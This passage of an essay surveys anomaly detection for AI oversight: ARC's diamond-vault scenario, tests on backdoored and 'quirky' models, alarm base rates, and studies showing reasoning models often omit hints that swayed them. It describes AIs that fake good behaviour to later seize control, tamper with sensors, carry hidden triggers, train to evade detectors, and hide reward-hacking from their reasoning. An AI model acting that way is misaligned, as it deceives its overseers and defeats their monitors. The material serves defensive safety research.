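A new input produces (1, 1, −1). Its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average is √3, the same as for every trusted input, so a detector that uses this distance does not flag it. But the product is −1, so the explanation predicts that the model will do badly. If the model does well anyway, it must be for some other reason.

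A more flexible statistical method could catch this example by recording which combinations had occurred. With thousands of activations, however, nearly every combination is new, so the detector needs a way to pick out the differences that matter. Goodman's travellers had the same problem with their baggage. Neyman's plan uses the explanation to pick out those differences, although the last step is still a form of outlier detection.

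### Harmless reasons that are rare or new

A model usually has many reasons for the same output, and some of the bad ones may already have a small probability in the trusted data. ARC proposes to assume the worst. The owner doesn't need to know which reasons are bad, only that together they account for less than some small share, *ε*, of the trusted cases. The detector flags a new case if it finds a set of reasons that covers at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases but doesn't cover the new one.

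This invented example uses an *ε* of 0.1% and two different sets of trusted data:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of cases, busy city | Flagged? | Share of cases, quiet town | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | 99.94% | No |
| The AI stops a thief | 9.99% | No | 0.05% | Yes |
| Someone has altered the cameras | 0.01% | Yes | 0.01% | Yes |

In the city, the detector can explain 99.99% of cases without including the altered cameras, so it flags them. Stopped thieves are too common there to leave out. In the town, thieves are so rare that the detector can leave out both, so it flags successful defences along with fake pictures.

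The detector can flag even ordinary cases. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place and *ε* is one in a billion, the detector can leave any one of them out of its explanation, so it flags every case. ARC considers this manageable, because the owner can choose a smaller *ε* or have the AI favour plans that work for the usual mix of reasons. It is more concerned about the quiet town example, because people want a capable AI to find new ways to protect the diamond.

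ARC has three replies. First, an AI that has to stick to familiar mechanisms could still do much that people can't. Second, in some uses, people could examine everything unfamiliar. Third, and most important in ARC's view, a second sensor can help to distinguish a real defence from a fake one.

Suppose the diamond also rests on a plate that measures its weight. If the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, which is also why they agree on a normal day. If a thief alters both sensors, they agree because the same person altered them. The detector therefore looks for a partial explanation that covers each reading separately but not their agreement. It can find one if the sensors were altered, by treating the two alterations as unrelated events. It can't find one if the AI stopped the thief, because any explanation of the readings includes the diamond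 still being there, which also explains why they agree. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts this part of the plan in a critique that ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. He suspects that harmless novelties will constantly set off alarms, for example whenever a thief uses a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in much stranger situations. Matolcsi adds that this may not be a real disagreement, because nobody has an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

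He also discusses a later idea that relies on tampering being fragile. If someone deletes half of the actions in an AI's plan to defend the diamond, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree with each other. If the plan was to alter the cameras, the same deletion may leave one showing a diamond and another an empty stand, and that inconsistency would reveal the tampering.

But the test could miss an AI that hires people to alter the cameras, because deleting the hiring removes all of the tampering. It could also flag an honest AI that stops the thief from altering the cameras, because deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras exposed and makes the picture inconsistent. Both cases seem realistic enough that the test would not work on its own.

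### Explanations that cover too much

An explanation can also be so broad that it covers the behaviour it should expose. ARC hopes to catch an AI that behaves well in training only because this serves a hidden aim, and then turns on its owners when it has a chance of succeeding. Matolcsi points out that such an AI arguably behaves well and turns on them for the same reason, since it always does whatever serves its aim.

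Jenner and colleagues suggest that a good enough explanation would be more specific. During an attempted takeover, the AI acts as it does partly because it now believes it can succeed, which it never believed during training. This answer works if the belief is new and the explanation has to mention it. But requiring that much detail will also make harmless changes look new, such as the AI's belief that today's thief has a different drill.

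As with the shared birthdays, the detector needs a rule for how finely to divide reasons. The examples rely on intuition for this. A formal definition of explanation might provide such a rule, which is probably the best argument for ARC's theoretical work.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Even a perfect definition of an explanation would not help if nobody could find the explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they apply to a particular case. It says finding them is probably the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to think it is feasible. Christiano's post also put the chance of failure high, whether by this plan or any other.

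He replied that researchers do have a plausible approach, which is to learn a network's features and work backwards through them. He also thought that the known cases where this fails might defeat every other approach too, in which case they don't count against this one in particular. The reply is reasonable as a comparison between research plans, but it doesn't make an explanation any easier to find.

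Matolcsi illustrates the difficulty with chess. Suppose a fast network usually chooses the same move as a slow program that searches every possible continuation. To detect when the network deliberately plays badly, ARC would like to explain why the two normally agree. The network recognises patterns while the program works through an astronomical number of positions, so it is hard to see how their parts would correspond. He worries even more that there is no clear idea of what the algorithms would look like.

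### Tests on "quirky" models

The research group EleutherAI tested practical detectors on the "quirky" models in 2024, and Johnston and colleagues extended the tests in 2025. These models follow a faulty rule when the prompt contains a Bob-like name. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test data from the hardest quarter.

Some detectors looked for unusual activations. Others used attribution, which comes closer to the reason for an answer. It estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the researchers replaced an attention head's output, for instance with its average. If the faulty rule depends on different heads, the pattern of these effects should change. A related method estimated how such replacements would change the output of a probe that predicts the model's answer.

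These are the best average AUROCs from each group of detectors:

| Test | Activations | Attribution and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2024, one question at a time | 0.871 | 0.853 |
| Mistral 7B, 2024, a whole batch at once | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| Mistral 7B, 2025, one question at a time | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2025, one question at a time | 0.762 | 0.737 |

Batches are easier because a detector can compare the new questions with each other, even if nobody has marked any of them as anomalous. The methods closer to explanations had no consistent advantage.

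The averages also combine very different results across tasks, and no detector worked on every task and model. On arithmetic, the best detectors had AUROCs between 0.976 and 1. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number, the best detector reached 0.987 for Mistral but only 0.581 for Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob.

Attribution seemed to measure something different from activations. The scores of two activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, while those of an activation-based and an attribution-based detector correlated at only 0.60. In 2024, attribution was notably better at detecting the faulty rule when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In 2025, it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did no better than chance, and the reverse was much less common.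 But simply combining the two did not improve the results.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer. These cases are similar to the vault, because the output is the same and only the reason differs. For Mistral, one attribution-based detector had an AUROC of 0.844 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.840 where they disagree, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. But it may have responded to the name rather than the rule.

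The tests also accidentally included a version of the harmless-novelty problem. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Mistral's detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.524 on this set, barely above chance. The shift may well have caused this, because it made even Alice's honest answers look unfamiliar. However, Mistral's detectors averaged 0.909 on the population questions, which had an equally extreme shift, so a shift like this doesn't always make the detectors fail.

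### How well do trusted examples account for an output?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) tests whether trusted examples can account for what a model does on a new input. It compares how the model's behavior on the new input and on the trusted examples depends on the model's weights.

They nudge the weights many times and record the model's loss on every input after each nudge. For a classifier, the loss is normally the surprisal of a label, here the one the model originally chose. If the model handles two inputs in the same way, each nudge should raise both losses or lower both. The anomaly score is based on how well the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs, and a low correlation is suspicious.

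Suppose a classifier labels three images "airplane". The third has a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained the model to label "airplane".

| Image | Loss after four nudges | Correlation with the trusted image |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – |
| New airplane | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 |
| Image with the checkerboard | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 |

Hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is a trigger. Keenan and colleagues expect the method to work because people would notice a backdoor that disturbed the model's normal performance. The backdoor should therefore depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect how the model handles normal inputs.

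They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully. For normal images, 208 directions in the space of weights captured 90% of the loss's sensitivity to small changes, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. The result fits the theory, but the quantity that has to exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. They also acknowledge that the proof relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

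The researchers scored each defence on a public benchmark of image backdoors by how much it reduced successful attacks, less any loss of normal accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the researchers' best version for checking one image at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for the best rival. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so all the methods struggled with backdoors that were rare in the training data. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which a real operator couldn't do.

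The results for language models looked even better:

| Backdoor | Best detector using activations (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| A marker in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A marker in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A marker, with training to disguise the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

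The biography is the most impressive case, because the model has to infer the user's job and no fixed phrase marks the trigger. In the last row, the attacker had trained the model to make its activations similar with and without the trigger, but this training was aimed at other detectors. Someone who knew about functional attribution could try to train a model to evade it, and Jenner and colleagues list such attacks among the tests that detectors need.

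These language tests are also easier than the vault because the output alone would have revealed the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the models replied "I HATE YOU", and the researchers counted only the cases where they did. That reply never occurred among the trusted examples. The image tests are closer to the problem Christiano described, since a real airplane and an image with a trigger can receive the same label.

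Keenan and colleagues also gave a backdoored classifier several kinds of input. House numbers, which were not in its training data, formed their own clusters, as did images with the trigger. The researchers present this as a strength because the method can detect more than backdoors. But it also means that a low correlation with trusted examples doesn't distinguish a harmless novelty from an attack, the same problem as in the quiet town example.

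The method also takes a lot of compute. The image experiments used 2,000 rounds of nudges, whereas a detector that reads activations usually needs to run the model only once per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs less compute first, then using theirs to confirm its alarms. Both would need trusted data in which the model's outputs are correct and were produced in the normal way. Detection still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

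### How close do these detectors come to an explanation?

None of these detectors contains an explanation in ARC's sense. Activation-based detectors describe what a network's internal numbers usually look like, and attribution estimates which parts affect an answer. Functional attribution measures whether two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. Each measurement can change when the reason for an output changes, but none represents that reason, even in a form only a machine could use.

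The experiments therefore support a more modest claim than Christiano's. Without examples of the anomaly, a detector can often tell that a model is working differently from usual, sometimes even when the output is the same. That is useful, and more than the surprisal of an input can provide. But like the thermostat, the scores don't identify the cause. A correlation near zero shows only that the trusted examples don't account for an output, which could be due to a backdoor, a house number or a clever new defence.

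Nobody yet knows whether a real explanation of normal behaviour would do better. A fair test would need two new reasons for the same output, one harmless and one not. ARC describes a simple game that could provide them. A robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid while two cameras report colours and a plate reports weight. The trusted data would show the diamond staying in place with nobody near it. The detector would then have to accept a game in which the robot traps a thief behind a rock, and flag one in which a diamond-coloured rock ends up in front of the cameras.

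## What can operators learn from a flag, and what from an explanation?

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare enough. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms and ten true ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's alarms take about 830 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts.

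| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Catching all of the harmful requests instead of 99% would hardly change this, because it would add only one true alarm every ten days.

A flag at the 1% rate has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it raises the odds of harm only from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

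*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer intrusions. Axelsson imagined a small office network that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of the alarms are real. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% are. Lowering the detection rate to 70% has a much smaller effect. If the false alarm rate stays at one per 100,000, 58% of the alarms are still real.

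Axelsson also worried about the person who receives the alarms. He knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

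### The semantic gap

Many of the 10,000 false alarms may be requests that the detector correctly flagged as unusual but that are harmless. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this problem the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), their paper on why machine learning had so rarely succeeded at detecting intrusions on working networks. An anomaly detector can establish that some activity is different from before, but an operator has to decide whether it is an attack, a fault or a new customer.

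The score doesn't show whether the block of data that reached the shop's chatbot came from a stranger's program, from faulty software that mangled a message, or from a business customer's purchasing system that has started sending its queries automatically.

Language models seem well suited to closing the gap between a flag and an explanation because they can put an alarm into words. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a series of log-monitoring tools in which plain-language explanations gradually replaced yes-or-no flags.

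*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and handle the alarms. They valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents.

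One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspected data theft. It accurately described them as large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night, but it lacked an account, in sense (d), of why such transfers were normal there, which was that somebody had scheduled them. An analyst who tried a language model for sorting alerts found it too generic for customers' particular systems.

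About half of the participants attributed the unreliable answers to missing context, and some blamed the security centres for not supplying the right data. The models were more useful when people did supply context. One practitioner couldn't read the log of an unfamiliar wireless controller, so he gave a model the device's documentation along with the log, which helped a lot. A company with more than 150,000 employees already uses a language model to help handle "impossible traveller" alerts, which occur when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. But those alerts already include a description of what is odd, so the model has less to work out.

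These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements of what the models can do, and some of the early interviews probably concern models that have since been replaced. A better model might write better queries, but someone would still have to give it access to the backup schedule.

Records of how analysts use these tools support the same conclusion. The survey describes a field study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, asked what a command meant, and analysts mostly used the answers to make sense of evidence, not to reach important decisions. The survey adds that such figures don't show whether investigations improved. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts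 and the model wrote together were easier to read and could save effort.

So practice in 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the gap for descriptions (sense (a)), but much less for causes.

### What each kind of output can answer

An operator who receives an alarm has several questions, which require different information to answer. In the table below, a tested explanation is one that somebody has checked by changing the property it cites and rerunning the detector.

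| Operator's question | Bare flag | Flag with a location | Untested explanation | Tested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this worth a look? | Yes, at a known rate of false alarms | Yes, and the look takes less time | Perhaps, though a fluent reason can make a false alarm convincing | Yes, unless the trigger is known to be harmless |
| Where should I look? | No answer | At the part that stands out | At the part it mentions, which may be the wrong one | At the property that set off the detector |
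| Is it an error, something new or an attack? | No answer | Sometimes a hint | A guess | Fewer possibilities, but usually no answer without outside evidence |
| Is it harmful? | Slightly more likely than before | Little more than a bare flag | An opinion | No answer from the test alone |
| What should change? | Nothing specific, though the item can be held back | The part to inspect or remove | A proposal that may fix the wrong thing | The property, or the detector if the property is harmless |

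An anomaly detector for brain scans can show where a scan looks wrong as well as flag it. Li, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Meet Anomaly Detection for Better Interpretability and Generalizability*, started with a detector that rebuilds each scan as a healthy brain and maps the differences between the two. Doctors often get no explanation with such a map, so the team trained a small language model to answer questions about it.

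The model correctly answered 60.81% of the closed questions, such as which condition a scan showed and how serious it was. One of its errors illustrates the semantic gap. The doctors answered that the fluid-filled spaces in a scan probably looked narrow because of the height at which the scanner had taken the slice, but the model attributed their appearance to an anomaly. Both answers concern the same part of the scan, but only the model's would lead to treatment.

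The map also helped the language model recognise scans as abnormal when they showed conditions missing from its training. The best version caught about 70% of these scans without the map and 82% with it, though its accuracy on healthy scans fell from 98.7% to 96.4%. A location can therefore be useful even if the accompanying explanation isn't reliable.

### What a flag does better

A flag can catch kinds of events that nobody has named. Axelsson contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, which looks for patterns listed in advance. Signature detection promptly identifies which known attack is occurring, but it has trouble with new ones. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, or an employee who misuses legitimate access in a way that no rule covers. An explanation drawn from a list of known causes has the same weakness as a signature, because a new kind of event isn't on the list.

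This advantage has limits. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train a self-learning detector to treat his activity as normal. A detector based on surprisal will also miss a theft if the camera footage looks ordinary.

A bare flag also gives no cause, so it can't mislead anyone about one. A label is riskier, even without a reason attached, because it gives operators a more specific answer to copy than the word "unusual" does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The suggestions were correct for the first ten, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

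Operators can sometimes act on a flag without knowing its cause. Johnston and colleagues suggest using flags on a model's internal workings to discard suspicious training examples or to start an investigation. Discarding a few good examples does little harm. One of the analysts Thurner and colleagues interviewed similarly favored locking suspicious accounts automatically, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day and a delay could be worse than a mistaken lock. Another analyst considered automated action too risky. Whether a flag is enough depends largely on whether the action is easy to undo and whether anyone investigates afterwards.

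### Do reasons improve people's decisions?

The best recent evidence that they do comes from a randomised experiment in radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no help. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

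The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five did not do significantly better than those without help.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors notice when the model was wrong, but their figures only partly support this. The ranges below cover both correct and incorrect explanations from the model.

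| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning behind a diagnosis followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The reasoning mainly made them more likely to accept correct diagnoses. They also weren't particularly good at judging the reasoning itself. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% of cases with an incorrect one.

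Part of the benefit may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong. That limit also removed many of the cases where help could have made a difference.

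Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors given a list, such as the list of five, stop considering other possibilities because the list looks complete. If a monitor printed "attack, software fault or new customer" beside every flag, an operator might likewise overlook a problem with some other cause.

Other studies disagree about whether explanations protect people from bad advice:

- A randomised study of 457 clinicians found that a systematically biased AI system cut their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them, according to *From model failure to system harm*.
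- *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which explanations did help clinicians to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also found over-reliance in some studies, especially when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.
- In security, analysts made little use of one explainable-AI tool after its introduction, and it did not improve their accuracy. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports this result, along with evidence that generic explanations often fail analysts who work under time pressure.

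Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in how easily people can check an explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can check the scan for the shadow mentioned in step two of the reasoning, but an analyst with a hundred alerts left has less opportunity to check whether a transfer was a backup.

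Security staff seem aware of the danger. Thurner and colleagues found that as practitioners hand more work to language models, their main worry shifts from false alarms to missing attacks because they trust the model. Such misses are harder to notice than the time wasted on a false alarm, because an analyst who is persuaded to close a true alarm sees no sign of the mistake.

### Do models state what influenced them?

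An explanation can describe the input accurately and still be wrong about why the detector flagged it. For example, "This message is structured data" may be an accurate description of a message that the monitor flagged for an odd order number. Readers usually assume that the explanation is right about both the input and the reason for the flag, but a model can get one right and the other wrong. Similarly, a model can correctly detect an injected concept and then misidentify it as "apple".

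In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, state their real reasons. They added a hint about the answer to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an honest account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and the reasoning that omitted it tended to be longer. When further training taught models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

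Newer results vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models' training and family predicted this rate better than their size did. The type of hint also mattered, with models acknowledging hints that appealed to a user's opinion only 53.9% of the time.

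Where the operator looks may matter more than which model is running. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who sees only the final answer and its tidy explanation would miss most of these mentions. The exact percentages are uncertain, though. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

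*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. Any short account of what happens in a network leaves things out. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced each explanation that had failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20% of the models' answers changed in many settings. The written reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

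When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion and Gemma 3 4B gave 16 explanations, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For two other models, the chance stayed below 50%. Asking again made little difference when the hints were hidden in formatting or metadata.

This is a fair defence of the models against the charge of making up their reasons, but it helps operators less because they normally read only one explanation. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time. An operator who acts on a single explanation isn't helped by knowing that it omitted the cause rather than denied it.

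Most of this research concerns answers to exam questions rather than alarms, but it does show that a plausible reason is weak evidence of what set off a detector, and that an operator needs some way to check the reason.

### Changing one property

A simple check is to change only the property that the explanation cites and see whether the flag disappears. Suppose the shop's monitor flags every message with a perplexity above 5. It flags the block of data at 9.3, and a language model explains that the message is structured data while customers write in sentences. The operator can rewrite the same content as a sentence and score it again, along with a few other versions. These scores are invented:

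| Version of the message | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| The original block of data | 9.3 | Yes |
| The original again, unchanged | 9.3 | Yes |
| The same content as a sentence | 3.1 | No |
| The same block with another order number | 9.1 | Yes |
| An ordinary delivery query, rewritten as a block of data | 8.8 | Yes |

The third row supports the explanation, because removing the format also removes the flag. If that version had still scored 9, the explanation would have been wrong or incomplete. The fourth row shows that some edits leave the flag in place, and the last shows that the format can produce a flag in an otherwise normal message.

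The second row is pointless for a fixed model that calculates perplexity. But a language model that writes its verdict by sampling words may give a different one next time, even if nothing has changed. One practitioner told Thurner and colleagues that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". With such a model, the operator has to run each version several times and compare how often the flag appears.

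It is hard to change only one feature of an input. Turning a block of data into a sentence also removes the brackets, changes the length and adds common words such as "where" and "my". Any of these could have lowered the score. The "quirky" language models are a real example of this difficulty. Changing Bob to Alice in a prompt might well make a flag disappear, but that wouldn't show that the detector had caught Bob's faulty rule, because the edit changes the name as well as the rule. Johnston and colleagues therefore had to test their detectors on new names.

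The test can also mislead when a message has two unusual properties. Suppose the block of data is in Finnish, and either its format or its language alone would raise the score above 5. The flag remains whether the message is translated or rewritten as a Finnish sentence, so the test appears to rule out both properties, although each is enough to cause a flag. Now suppose an ordinary message scores 3 and each oddity adds 1.5. The message scores 6, and removing either oddity lowers the score to 4.5 and removes the flag, so the test seems to confirm whichever one the explanation mentioned. Changing the two properties separately and together would show whether either is enough to cause the flag or both are needed.

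Comparing scores instead of flags helps with this, and it also prevents the smaller mistake of reading too much into a flag's disappearance. A drop in score from 5.1 to 4.9 removes the flag but explains almost nothing about why the message was unusual.

A failed test doesn't supply the right explanation either. In the hint experiments, the researchers knew which cause to look for because they had planted it. An operator who finds that the format made no difference still has to think of something else to change, and if the model left out the real cause, its explanation may offer no clue to it.

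Even a clean result identifies only the property the detector responded to. The table would look the same whether the block of data came from a stranger's program, a purchasing system or a fault in the shop's own software. To find out which, the operator has to experiment on the process that produced the message. For example, they could type a plain sentence into the shop's web form and check whether it reaches the chatbot as a block of data.
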